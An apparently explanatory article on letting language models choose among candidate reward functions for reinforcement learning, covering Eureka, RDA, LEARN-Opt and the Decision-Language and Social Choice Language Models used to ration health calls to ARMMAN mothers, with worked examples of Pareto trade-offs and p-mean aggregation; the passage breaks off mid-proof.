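# Letting a language model choose among candidate reward functions

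## Choosing a reward function when success cannot be scored

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number after each action. The reward function, normally a short piece of code, calculates these numbers, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The behaviour it learns is called its policy. Engineers have used this method to train robots to walk and programs to race at champion level in video games, and in each case someone first had to write the reward function.

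Writing a reward function is slow work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. Language models, which can write code, have since taken over much of this work. A model can produce many candidate reward functions from a written goal, so the difficulty is now in choosing one. Designers can leave that choice to a computer if they have a numerical score of success they trust. Without one, some designers now ask a language model to choose, as a substitute for human judgement.

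### Why the code is not enough

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy driving task in which a sensible-looking reward function goes wrong. The function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a crash. A car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so training favours it over the parked car, though most people would rather the car stayed parked. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for training to favour the parked car, and no one could work out that figure by reading the code, because it depends on how often the trained car crashes.

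Experienced people do not reliably predict which reward function will train the better agent. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world with food and water in its corners. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to go as many steps as possible without being hungry. When participants saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 sample runs, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function". When the researchers added a score showing how well each reward function's ordering of the runs matched the expert's, the success rate rose to between 93% and 95%. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own success measure, which made the score unusually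 helpful, so the 65% is more informative.

Training is also unpredictable because the same reward function can do well or badly depending on the learning algorithm and its settings. In one real run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reproduces, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

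### The selection problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward that an agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which its designer judges the result. Later work keeps that separation. Suppose there are candidates $R_1, \dots, R_n$. A learning procedure $\mathcal{A}$ trains a policy $\pi_i = \mathcal{A}(R_i)$ on each, and a function $F$ scores policies as the designers would. The best candidate is then

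$$i^* = \arg\max_i F(\pi_i),$$

the one whose policy gets the highest score. (Training involves chance, so a careful version averages $F$ over several runs.) With $F$ in hand there is nothing to deliberate about. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) is a case where it exists: a simulator measures how well the network performs under each policy, and those measurements are the score.

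Without $F$, a selector has to rely on the brief $b$, which states the goal in writing, and an outcome summary $o_i$ for each policy, such as a video, a table of results, or a paragraph on who benefited and by how much. It uses these to form an estimate $\hat F(b, o_i)$ for each candidate and picks the one with the highest value. Only the order of the estimates affects the choice, so researchers judge selectors by how well their ranking agrees with the true one (Kendall's tau) or by how much value is lost when the top choice is wrong (regret).

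Both substitutes, the summary and the brief, lose information. If the summary omits something the designers care about, two policies that they would rank far apart can look identical, and no selector can tell them apart. If the brief omits it, the selector may well detect the difference but has no instruction about which policy to prefer. It then chooses by its default preference, which is whatever it favours when the brief does not cover a point or is ambiguous.

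*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why a designer might not write down a fitness metric $F$, drawn from work on a racing game. Success may be too vague or complicated to define as a number, such as winning races while showing good sportsmanship, which most people recognise but is hard to code. Evaluating $F$ may take too many resources, as when it consists of expert opinion. Designing $F$ is also not necessarily any easier than designing the reward function. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) likewise starts from the position that designers cannot assume a ground-truth reward, and describes how most practitioners instead watch the trained agent and adjust the reward function. Watching the agents is practical for a handful of policies, but an automated search can produce hundreds.

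### Eureka and the score it starts from

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities introduced in 2023, is the model for much of what came later. It works in rounds:

1. A language model (GPT-4 in the original) reads the task description and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed, and writes 16 candidates.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
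3. A fitness metric $F$ scores the policies, and the candidate with the top score survives.
4. The system summarises in text how each component of the winning reward function behaved during training. The model reads that summary alongside the winning code and writes 16 revised candidates.

For each task, Ma and colleagues made five runs of five rounds each, generating 400 candidate reward functions in total. The resulting reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

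All of this depends on step 3, which needs a metric that Eureka does not supply. The published algorithm lists $F$ as a required input, along with the task description and the simulator code. In the experiments, $F$ came with the benchmarks, such as forward progress for a running robot or a yes-or-no success check for two-handed manipulation. Ma and colleagues define reward design as finding a reward function that is easier to learn from than an existing ground-truth one whose signal is too sparse. Eureka therefore uses a score that the designers trust to find one that an agent can learn from. Without a trusted score, a designer can still have the model write candidates and train agents on them, but cannot carry out the selection step.

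Ma and colleagues also concede that the metric may not match what people want, and one of their tests supports this. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with the usual metric guiding the revisions and once with a person's written comments guiding them. The metric-guided version ran faster, scoring 7.53 against 5.58 on forward velocity, but 15 of 20 people who watched both videos preferred the slower, steadier runner. The test compared only one pair of policies and had few viewers, but selecting for speed alone would have kept the policy that most viewers liked less.

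### Where current systems get their success signal

Most of Eureka's successors have improved the search without changing the source of the score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tabulates twelve systems by the signal they use to rank candidates. Eight rank by a benchmark score (one of them, REvolve, originally used people's preferences), two do not rank at all, and two rely on a model's judgement.

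*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) belongs with the eight because it still measures success with a formula that somebody wrote for each of its 17 tasks. It replaces Eureka's rule of keeping the best candidate with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and divides effort between promising branches and unexplored ones. Each node holds a reward function and its training results. A language model rates how likely each reward function is to yield an expert-level policy, but this rating only helps decide which branch to extend next. It matters chiefly in the early rounds, when every candidate scores near zero, and its weight shrinks as the search goes on.

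Some of those formulas measure only part of the task. In one task, a pair of robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The formula checks whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, but it has no term for the water.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a method that selects among candidate reward functions without a success score. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, breaks the instruction into subtasks. After training, the model looks at frames from three runs of each policy and marks every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. RDA selects the candidate with the highest average mark and uses the model's written criticisms to guide the next round. On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for how faithfully the behaviour followed the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but its task success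 rate was slightly lower.

That result has two limits. First, the hand-written metric no longer decides which candidate is selected, but it is still in the candidates. The model reads the benchmark's success condition in the simulator code, and Lee and colleagues print a sample reward function in which the bonus for meeting that condition has a weight of 8 while no other component exceeds 2. Second, the faithfulness scores came from another language model, so they show that one model's choices satisfy another model's reading of the instruction, which people may read differently.

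*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests the selection step more cleanly by comparing two versions of an improved RDA that differ only in whether a model's rating or the benchmark's own reward ranks the candidates. Over 21 tasks, the version using the benchmark's reward came first and the version using the model's rating came second, ahead of all six published methods in the comparison. A model's rating can evidently work well in place of a missing score, at least when results are measured by the benchmark score itself.

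For the racing game, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had models compare trained drivers in pairs, ranked the drivers from the results, and asked a person to comment only on the top one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system in which the model writes its own performance metrics from the task description. These metrics give a numerical score, but they are likely to miss anything the description leaves out.

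### Brief, metric and intended objective

A selector may be tracking any of three things: the brief, a metric that someone wrote down, or the intended objective, meaning what the designers would endorse on seeing the resulting behaviour, whether or not they ever wrote it down. One of RDA's humanoid tasks pulls them apart. The robot has to deliver a package. The metric checks whether the box ends up within 0.1 metres of its destination. The brief tells the robot to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. What Lee and colleagues had in mind was a gentle push with both hands. Their experiments turned up three ways of moving the box:

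| Behaviour | Metric | Brief, read literally | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the box to the goal | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Leans its torso on the box and shoves | Met | Met | Not met |
| Pushes gently with both hands | Met | Met | Met |

The metric gives a selector no reason to prefer any of the three, and a literal reading of the brief rules out only the throw. RDA did require two hands, but the instruction that Lee and colleagues quote does not mention hands. The model added that requirement when it divided the task into subtasks. The researchers agreed with it, so here the model's default choice matched the designers' intent.

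A policy can score well on a metric and still behave dangerously or unnaturally. In tests for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, nine of the 67 trained policies earned over three-quarters of the available reward, and the two researchers who rated the videos found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much.

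Flaws in briefs are harder to notice. Briefs tend to state what to achieve but not how, and the same researchers found some task descriptions that were plainly inaccurate. A complete brief also can't always be written. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues point out that when the standard of success exists only in a user's head, the user often works out what it is by watching agents get it wrong. The intended objective is then only partly formed when the reward function is chosen, so a selector that followed the brief perfectly could still choose badly.

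People disagree about who should choose the reward function. One view is that the model should choose outright, as it does in the Decision-Language Model, a system for allocating public-health resources. A more cautious view is that the model should score each outcome, while people set the rule that turns the scores into a decision. A third view is that people should choose, even if models help write the candidates or describe the results.

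## The case for letting the model choose

Most people can recognise a back flip without being able to write a formula for one, and a model may be able to do the same. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues based their racing system on the hypothesis that current models can tell good behaviour from bad as well as people can. If they are right, a model can look at what each trained agent did and pick the best one.

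A person might still judge better than the model, but there are too many comparisons to make. Each round of Eureka produces 120 pairs of candidates, so the 25 rounds that Ma and colleagues ran for each task would require 3,000 comparisons, or 50 hours at a minute each. The reviewers would also have to be available throughout the search, because each round in a run builds on earlier winners.

A metric would save people from having to watch the results, but writing one takes some work even for a goal as simple as "run forward as fast as possible". In the public version of Eureka, the score for a four-legged robot depends on a simulator variable that is not among the robot's observations. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* includes the extra code that turns this score into a plain average of forward speed. Other tasks have several metrics and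 no agreed way to combine them. In the robot navigation system described in *EvoNav* (2026), a language model reads each candidate's results on several measures after full training and makes the final ranking.

Goals also change. A charity that wants to favour one group of clients this month and another next month would need a new metric each time, but it could describe each new goal to a language model in a sentence.

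The model only has to choose better than the method the designers would otherwise use, which is probably a hastily written metric or a pick from the few candidates that somebody had time to watch.

### Rationing phone calls

The best-known system that works this way comes from public health. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that about 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can persuade a mother to keep listening, but ARMMAN can make only 1,000 of these calls a week, and 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time (*Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits*, 2025). At that rate, calling each mother once would take nearly four years.

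Researchers treat the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces many slot machines, or "arms", and can pull only a few of them. Here each mother is an arm and each call is a pull. The arms are restless because a mother's state can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls her. ARMMAN counts her as engaged ($s=1$) if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and as not engaged ($s=0$) otherwise. The model has four probabilities for each mother, which give her chance of being engaged next week for each combination of current state and whether she is called.

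Each week the health workers can call at most $K$ mothers, and the planner wants the highest total reward over the long run. Nobody can solve this exactly for thousands of mothers, so the usual method gives each mother a priority score, the Whittle index:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s, \text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s, \text{call})\}$$

$Q_\lambda$ is the expected long-run reward if every week without a call earns a bonus of $\lambda$. The index is the smallest bonus that makes calling and not calling equally attractive. A high index means a call would do a lot of good, and the $K$ mothers with the highest indices get the calls.

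The standard reward function is $R(s) = s$, or one point for every engaged mother. Verma and colleagues report that in a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calls planned with this function cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no live calls, while calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5%. But the function treats all mothers alike, so if ARMMAN wants to favour the oldest mothers, or those who cannot read, somebody has to rewrite $R$.

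### From a request to a choice

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, describe a system that rewrites $R$ from a one-sentence request. They tested it only in simulation and never used it to plan ARMMAN's real calls. One of their requests was "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The system handles it as follows:

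1. Google's Gemini Pro model receives the request, a list of the features recorded for each mother (age band, income, education and so on), and instructions for writing the code.
2. The model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. For each candidate, the system trains a policy on a simulated population of 48 mothers. Their behaviour follows probabilities that the researchers estimated from a seven-week study of 7,668 real mothers.
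4. The system runs each policy and works out how the benefit was divided. If $S_i$ is the number of weeks that mother $i$ spent engaged, then the share of group $g$ is

$$P(g) = \frac{\sum_{i \in g} S_i}{\sum_i S_i}.$$

5. A new prompt shows the model the request, the candidates and these shares, broken down by age, income, education, language, phone ownership, preferred calling time and registering organisation. It tells the model to name the most effective reward function. The winner then goes into the prompt for a second round, in which the model writes two more candidates.

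For the request about the oldest mothers, one candidate gave extra reward for engaged mothers aged 31 to 60, and the other gave it only for those aged 41 to 60. The age shares came out like this:

| Age group | Extra reward for ages 31–60 | Extra reward for ages 41–60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 18.18% | 17.42% |
| 21–30 | 27.75% | 26.24% |
| 31–40 | 22.95% | 21.78% |
| 41–50 | 2.95% | 2.90% |
| 51–60 | 28.17% | 31.65% |

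The model picked the second candidate, under which the oldest group has the larger share. This choice agrees with the researchers' own reward function for the request, which the system never saw and which gives the extra reward only to ages 51 to 60.

The summary omits information that a careful reviewer would want. It gives shares of the total but not the total itself. A policy could raise the oldest group's share by reaching more older mothers or by letting younger ones drop out. The percentages could look the same in both cases, even though letting younger mothers drop out would conflict with the request to keep "prioritizing all". The summary also covers each feature separately. When the request was to favour middle-aged mothers who speak Marathi, it showed that 83% of the benefit went to ages 31 to 40 and 83% to Marathi speakers, but it gave no figure for mothers in both groups.

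It is also unclear how much the model relied on the summary. Behari and colleagues say the model chose purely from simulated outcomes, but the prompts in their paper show each candidate's code next to its shares. The code names the age bands, so the model could have made the same choice without looking at the outcomes.

### How well it worked

Behari and colleagues tried 16 requests, each with 200 random seeds. (A seed fixes the sample of mothers and the chance elements of training.) For every request they wrote a reference reward function by hand and used it to score the policies:

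$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

A policy that calls mothers at random scores 0, and a policy trained on the reference function scores 1. The old reward function, which treats all mothers alike, averaged 0.57. Reward functions that Gemini wrote in one attempt averaged 0.87. The full system, with what Behari and colleagues call reflection, averaged 0.93 and beat the old reward function on all 16 requests. (A table in their appendix gives 0.85 instead of 0.87, and 0.92 instead of 0.93.)

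These results are good evidence that a model can turn a sentence into a usable reward function. They provide much less evidence about whether it can choose well among several, because most of the improvement, from 0.57 to 0.87, came before the model chose anything.

The remaining gain, from 0.87 to 0.93, also cannot be attributed to selection alone. The version without reflection neither chooses between candidates nor writes a second round, so the comparison measures the combined effect of selection and refinement. With only two candidates per round, picking at random would select the better one half the time. The researchers' baselines do not include a version that keeps the second round but picks winners at random. Such a version would show how much the model's choices contributed.

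Refinement can matter a great deal. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes both the reward function and the rule for what the agent observes. On a hard grid-world task, the best design after repeated testing and revision succeeded 76% of the time. The researchers also drew 30 unrevised designs independently from the same model. These averaged 0.8%, and the best fell far short of 76%, so even a perfect selector could not have matched the revision process by choosing among them.

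The benefit of reflection was also uneven. It raised the score significantly on eight of the 16 requests, with the largest gain on the request about mothers who prefer evening calls and registered through an NGO (0.67 to 0.90). The score fell on four requests, including the request to favour both the youngest and the oldest, where it dropped from 1.00 to 0.92. When Behari and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that told the model to reason step by step, reflection helped on eight requests and hurt on seven, and the average score rose by less than 0.02.

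The reference functions are also open to doubt. All 16 give 0.1 for any engaged mother, plus 2 if she belongs to the favoured group. The sample prompt in the appendix contains a worked example with the same two numbers, so a model that copied the example was already close to the "right" answer. The numbers fit the requests rather loosely. An engaged mother in the favoured group earns 2.1 and any other engaged mother earns 0.1, a ratio of 21 to 1, even when the request is to "slightly focus" on a group. A planner who meant "slightly" might well have preferred the rejected candidate in the example above, which had a ratio of 7 to 3.

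A high score therefore means the system came close to the researchers' formula, which may differ from what a health programme's staff would endorse. Behari and colleagues accept that vague requests may need a person's input, and they disagree with the model's choice in one case they print, about mothers with technical trouble reaching a phone. When a request names two groups, the model is left to decide how to balance one group's gain against the other's loss. Some of the same researchers developed the Social Choice Language Model in response to this criticism.

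In a follow-up study, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week. They compared the Decision-Language Model, now running on Gemini 2.0, with a small model they had fine-tuned to write reward functions. The Decision-Language Model scored 6,073 under the reference functions, and the best version of the small model scored 5,905. The method therefore still performed well on a population more than 40 times as large, although its running time grows in proportion to the number of mothers because it has to simulate them all.

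The same study gives a reason to be cautious about model judges. To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare 9,500 pairs of reward functions, ten times each. They then fine-tuned the small model on these preferences by a standard method, and it scored 5,465. When they reversed 30% of the preferences, the score rose to 5,707. They think the judge's preferences were already very noisy, and that the added noise kept the small model from learning accidental patterns in them.

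### What the theoretical guarantee assumes

Behari and colleagues also argue mathematically that their procedure can find a good reward function. They assume the right reward function is a weighted sum of features, $R^*(s,z) = w^{*\top}\phi(s,z)$, where $z$ describes a mother, $\phi$ turns her state and description into a list of features, and only a few of the weights in $w^*$ are above zero. They also assume that the model can already identify which features matter, which leaves only the sizes of their weights to be found.

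Let $V(w, w^*)$ be the value that the model assigns to the outcomes that weights $w$ produce. The central assumption is that $V$ is monotone. For any two sets of weights $u$ and $v$,

$$|u_i - w^*_i| \ge |v_i - w^*_i| \ \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad V(u, w^*) \le V(v, w^*).$$

If every weight in $v$ is at least as close to its correct value as the same weight in $u$, the model rates $v$ at least as highly as $u$.

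Monotonicity makes the search easy. The procedure starts every weight at the lowest value on a grid, raises one weight at a time, and moves on to the next when the rating stops improving. With ten possible values for each of three weights, this takes about 30 steps, whereas trying every combination would take 1,000. Behari and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could carry out this search, but not that Gemini does.

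The guarantee depends on the assumption that the selector always prefers the closer candidate, and whether it does is most of what is in dispute. The proof adds only that a selector with such good judgement leads efficiently to good weights.

The monotonicity guarantee also doesn't cover many real choices. In the example about the oldest mothers, the model's pick is at least as close to the reference function on every weight, so a monotone selector would never rate it lower. But for the request about middle-aged Marathi speakers, the reference function gives 0.1 for any engaged mother and adds 2 for Marathi speakers aged 31 to 50. One candidate kept the 0.1 but added 3.5. The other added the correct 2, but only for those aged 31 to 40, and gave every engaged mother 2 instead of 0.1. Each is closer on some weights and further off on others, so monotonicity allows either choice. The model picked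 the first, which seems sensible.

The definition has a problem too. Doubling every weight in a reward function does not change which policy is best. If the right weights are 0.1 for any engaged mother and 2 extra for the oldest, then 0.2 and 4 lead to the same outcomes, and anyone who judges by outcomes must rate both pairs equally. Weights of 0.2 and 2 give the oldest mothers about half the relative emphasis, but they are at least as close to the right weights as 0.2 and 4 are. A monotone selector must therefore rate them at least as highly as 0.2 and 4, and so at least as highly as the right weights. A selector that rated them lower because of the weaker emphasis would violate the monotonicity assumption.

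### Letting the model write the metric

The Decision-Language Model relies on a new judgement from the language model in every round. LEARN-Opt, which Franklin Cardenoso and Wouter Caarls built in 2025, instead has the language model set a standard in code at the start. The language model reads a description of the robot and its task, reasons about what good performance would look like, and proposes a metric. It then writes one program that calculates the metric from the recorded behaviour and another that ranks the candidates by the results. Together the two programs form an analyser. The system repeats this process to make three analysers. In every round, each analyser picks its top-ranked candidate, and the majority decides.

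After the first stage, selection needs no further calls to a language model. Anyone can also read the metrics, so a designer who disagrees with a choice can find out what produced it. Other systems have used model-written judge programs for different purposes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes R\*, a successor to Eureka in which these programs compare short stretches of behaviour and the system adjusts the numbers inside each reward function to fit the comparisons.

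Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, using a small and cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano. Eureka had human-written metrics to select by, and LEARN-Opt had only its own. Each system ran ten times per task, with eight candidates in each round. The researchers then trained new agents on each final reward function with four fresh seeds and scored them by the human-written metrics. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt that used the human metrics in place of its own. The averages over ten runs were:

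| Task and human-written metric | Original reward function | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant (four-legged robot): forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
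| Robot arm: share of time with cabinet open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On average, LEARN-Opt did better than Eureka on two tasks and worse on three, and neither matched the original hand-written reward function on any of them. One of LEARN-Opt's two wins, on the cabinet task, has little to do with selection, since Cardenoso and Caarls traced Eureka's failure there to a mismatch between the stated objective and the source code that Eureka reads.

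The researchers put more weight on the best result from the ten runs, which favours LEARN-Opt. Its best reward function beat Eureka's on pole balancing, on the ant (8.07 against 7.82) and on the cabinet (0.52 against 0.26), and was slightly behind on the other two tasks. However, they used the human-written metrics to find the best of the ten. A designer without such a metric cannot do that and should expect a result closer to the average.

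The last column of the table comes closest to showing how much performance is lost by trusting the model's own metrics. With human metrics, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the quadcopter's average error fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The standard deviation between runs fell to less than a fifth of its previous value on both tasks. Results for the humanoid and the cabinet hardly changed, and pole balancing got worse. Better selection may not account for all of the improvement, because the system also feeds the metric's values back to the model when it revises the winning candidate. But both versions included this refinement process, so this is a fairer test of the success signal than the Decision-Language Model's comparison.

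Cardenoso and Caarls also tested selection alone. They randomly sampled 150 sets of trained candidates and checked how often LEARN-Opt picked the candidate that scored best on the human metric. Adding analysers improved accuracy up to three, with no significant gain after that. Giving each analyser more metrics reduced accuracy. That may be because these tasks have one natural measure, forward speed, and any additional metric measures something else and dilutes it.

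The levelling-off at three suggests that the analysers tend to make the same mistakes. If each analyser picked the better of two candidates 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three analysers and 84% with five, so a larger council should keep helping. But all the analysers come from the same model and the same description, and voting cannot correct an omission they share.

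### Easy tests and harder ones

The human-written metrics made it possible to check LEARN-Opt's choices, but they also made the test easy. The ant's objective was to "run forward as fast as possible", which nearly states the metric. The pole-balancing description defines upright as a pole angle of zero, and the human metric measures the deviation from zero. The quadcopter's description lists its distance from the target among the available readings. Cardenoso and Caarls wrote these descriptions, partly from the simulator's source code, and the model had little left to work out. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because researchers can check a selector only on tasks that already have a trusted score, and most of those tasks don't need a selector.

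One way around this is to take a task with a known goal and leave part of the goal out of the reward function. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) does this with a simulated lunar lander. The goal included landing on the left, which the game's standard reward ignores. A small Gemini model was given the goal and written descriptions of flights, and it chose the left landing in 98% of the pairs that had one left and one right landing. The case for model selection depends on this ability to apply a requirement that the hand-written reward function lacks.

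The researchers then trained agents directly on the model's rankings of flights in progress, without a reward function. The share of landings on the left rose from 52% under the standard reward to 99%, but the share of flights that landed successfully fell from 81% to 27%. With an earlier version of the flight descriptions, none of the agents landed at all, so the result depended on the wording of the descriptions as well as on the model.

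## The case for letting the model score while people set the rule

A health programme may want to favour both older mothers and mothers with low incomes, but these aims compete for the same phone calls. The Decision-Language Model leaves the balance between them to the language model. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) treat it as a decision for the programme's staff. In their system, the Social Choice Language Model, a language model writes the candidate reward functions and helps score them, but the user chooses the formula that picks the winner.

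The name comes from social choice, the study of how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision. Each clause of the request acts as a voter, and the reward functions are the candidates.

### Why two aims have no single best candidate

One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every clause and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front. Picking a dominated candidate is a mistake whatever the user's priorities are, provided the clauses cover everything the user cares about. Switching between two candidates on the front improves the result on one clause but worsens it on another, so the choice depends on priorities that the user may never have stated.

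When Verma and colleagues gave the Decision-Language Model requests of this kind, it picked candidates from very different parts of the front, and some clearly favoured one group over the other. In many other cases it picked a dominated candidate, meaning that another candidate in the pool would have served one group better without serving the other worse. Some of these picks harmed one of the groups the model was supposed to favour. Verma and colleagues illustrate both problems with plots of single cases and do not count how often each occurred.

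Those tests used Gemini Pro, now an old model. Newer models make fewer outright errors but still settle trade-offs that nobody has specified. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1-sol compare pairs of short answers on five pass-or-fail criteria. In 400 of the comparisons (200 pairs, each shown in both orders), each answer was better on at least one criterion, and the instructions did not explain how to weigh them. The model named a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it did not mention any assumption that would justify the choice. When the instructions gave it a rule, to name a winner only if one answer dominated the other, it followed the rule and named none.

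The balance a model strikes by default also varies with the setting. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models hand out work to a simulated community, and most favoured total productivity even when this caused severe inequality. Limiting the length of the models' answers strengthened this tendency, and threats or temptations in the prompt weakened it. By contrast, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), a study of medical decisions, found that all 11 models ranked justice, which they mostly took to mean equal distribution, above benefit to the patient. The form of the question can also matter. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced the most equal division when they had to devise one, but consistently preferred it when choosing from a list.

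A designer therefore can't count on predicting which balance a model will strike. There is also no agreed standard of fairness for the model to apply. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that several formal definitions exist and that none of them can always be satisfied.

### Scoring each clause and combining the scores

The Social Choice Language Model works in three steps:

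1. A language model writes and refines candidates in rounds, as in the Decision-Language Model. Five rounds of four candidates each give a pool of 20.
2. A scorer gives every candidate a separate score on each clause of the request.
3. The user's formula combines each candidate's scores into one number, and the highest number wins.

The first step still relies on the model's judgement, because its pick in each round influences what it writes next. If those picks keep favouring one group, the pool may contain few candidates that help the other, and the formula can only choose from that pool. *ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly by having a model write one reward component for each of the user's requirements and then propose various weights for them, which produces candidates spread across the Pareto set.

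A general reason to score clauses separately is that people who rate something on several criteria at once tend to let one impression colour the rest. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and researchers have found related effects in language models. For that reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language-model judges score one criterion at a time in the main tests.

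Verma and colleagues built two scorers. For the simulator scorer, the Decision-Language Model writes a reward function for a single clause, such as "prioritise older mothers". The scorer then simulates each candidate's policy and measures the reward that policy earns under this function, as a percentage change from the standard reward function. The model scorer, which is quicker, gives a language model the clause, the candidate's code and the simulated benefits for each group, and the language model rates the candidate from 1 to 5.

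The formulas come from a family called the generalised $p$-means. For a candidate with positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$ on $\ell$ clauses,

$$f_p(s_1, \dots, s_\ell) = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

The user chooses $p$. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average, so the candidate with the largest sum wins (the utilitarian rule). As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, so the candidate with the largest product wins (the Nash rule). As $p$ approaches $-\infty$ only each candidate's lowest score counts (the egalitarian rule).

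Suppose candidate A scores 9 on the first clause and 1 on the second, while candidate B scores 5 and 4:

| Rule | Candidate A (9, 1) | Candidate B (5, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum | 10 | 9 | A |
| Nash: product | 9 | 20 | B |
| Egalitarian: minimum | 1 | 4 | B |

Both candidates are on the Pareto front, and the scores alone don't make either one correct. The preferred candidate switches from A to B at a $p$ of about 0.74, so B wins under most of the family.

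Users can also give the clauses different weights. If the second clause counts double, the weighted sums are 11 for A and 13 for B, and B wins under the utilitarian rule as well. A planner can use the weights to express a word like "slightly", which the Decision-Language Model had to interpret by itself.

The scale of the scores matters too. If the first clause's scores were half as large, A would have 4.5 and 1 and B would have 2.5 and 4, and the utilitarian choice would switch to B. The Nash choice would stay the same, since halving one clause's scores halves every product. Whoever puts the clauses on a common scale therefore makes part of the trade-off, even if it looks like a technical step.

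Splitting the request can also change its meaning. "Prioritise older mothers and low-income mothers" could mean mothers in either group or only those in both. Verma and colleagues give an example with one reward function for each reading. Separate scores, like the Decision-Language Model's summaries, include no figure for mothers in both groups, so a planner who cares mainly about those mothers would need to make "older and low-income" a separate clause.

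### How much wrong scores can cost

Scores from a simulator or a language model will contain errors. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the damage when the errors are proportional to the scores. Let $s(R)$ be the true scores of candidate $R$ and $\tilde s(R)$ the measured ones, and suppose that for every candidate and clause

$$\alpha\, s(R) \le \tilde s(R) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, s(R), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

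With $\alpha = 0.9$, each measured score lies between 90% and about 111% of the true one.

The proof uses two properties of $p$-means. Raising a score never lowers the result, and multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the result by the same constant. The combined scores therefore obey the same limits as the individual ones. Now let $R^*$ be the candidate that is truly best under the user's formula and $\tilde R$ the one that wins on the measured scores. Then

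$$f_p(s(\tilde R)) \;\ge\; \alpha f_p(\tilde s(\tilde R)) \;\ge\; \alpha f_p(\tilde s(R^*)) \;\ge\; \alpha^2 f_p(s(R^*)).$$

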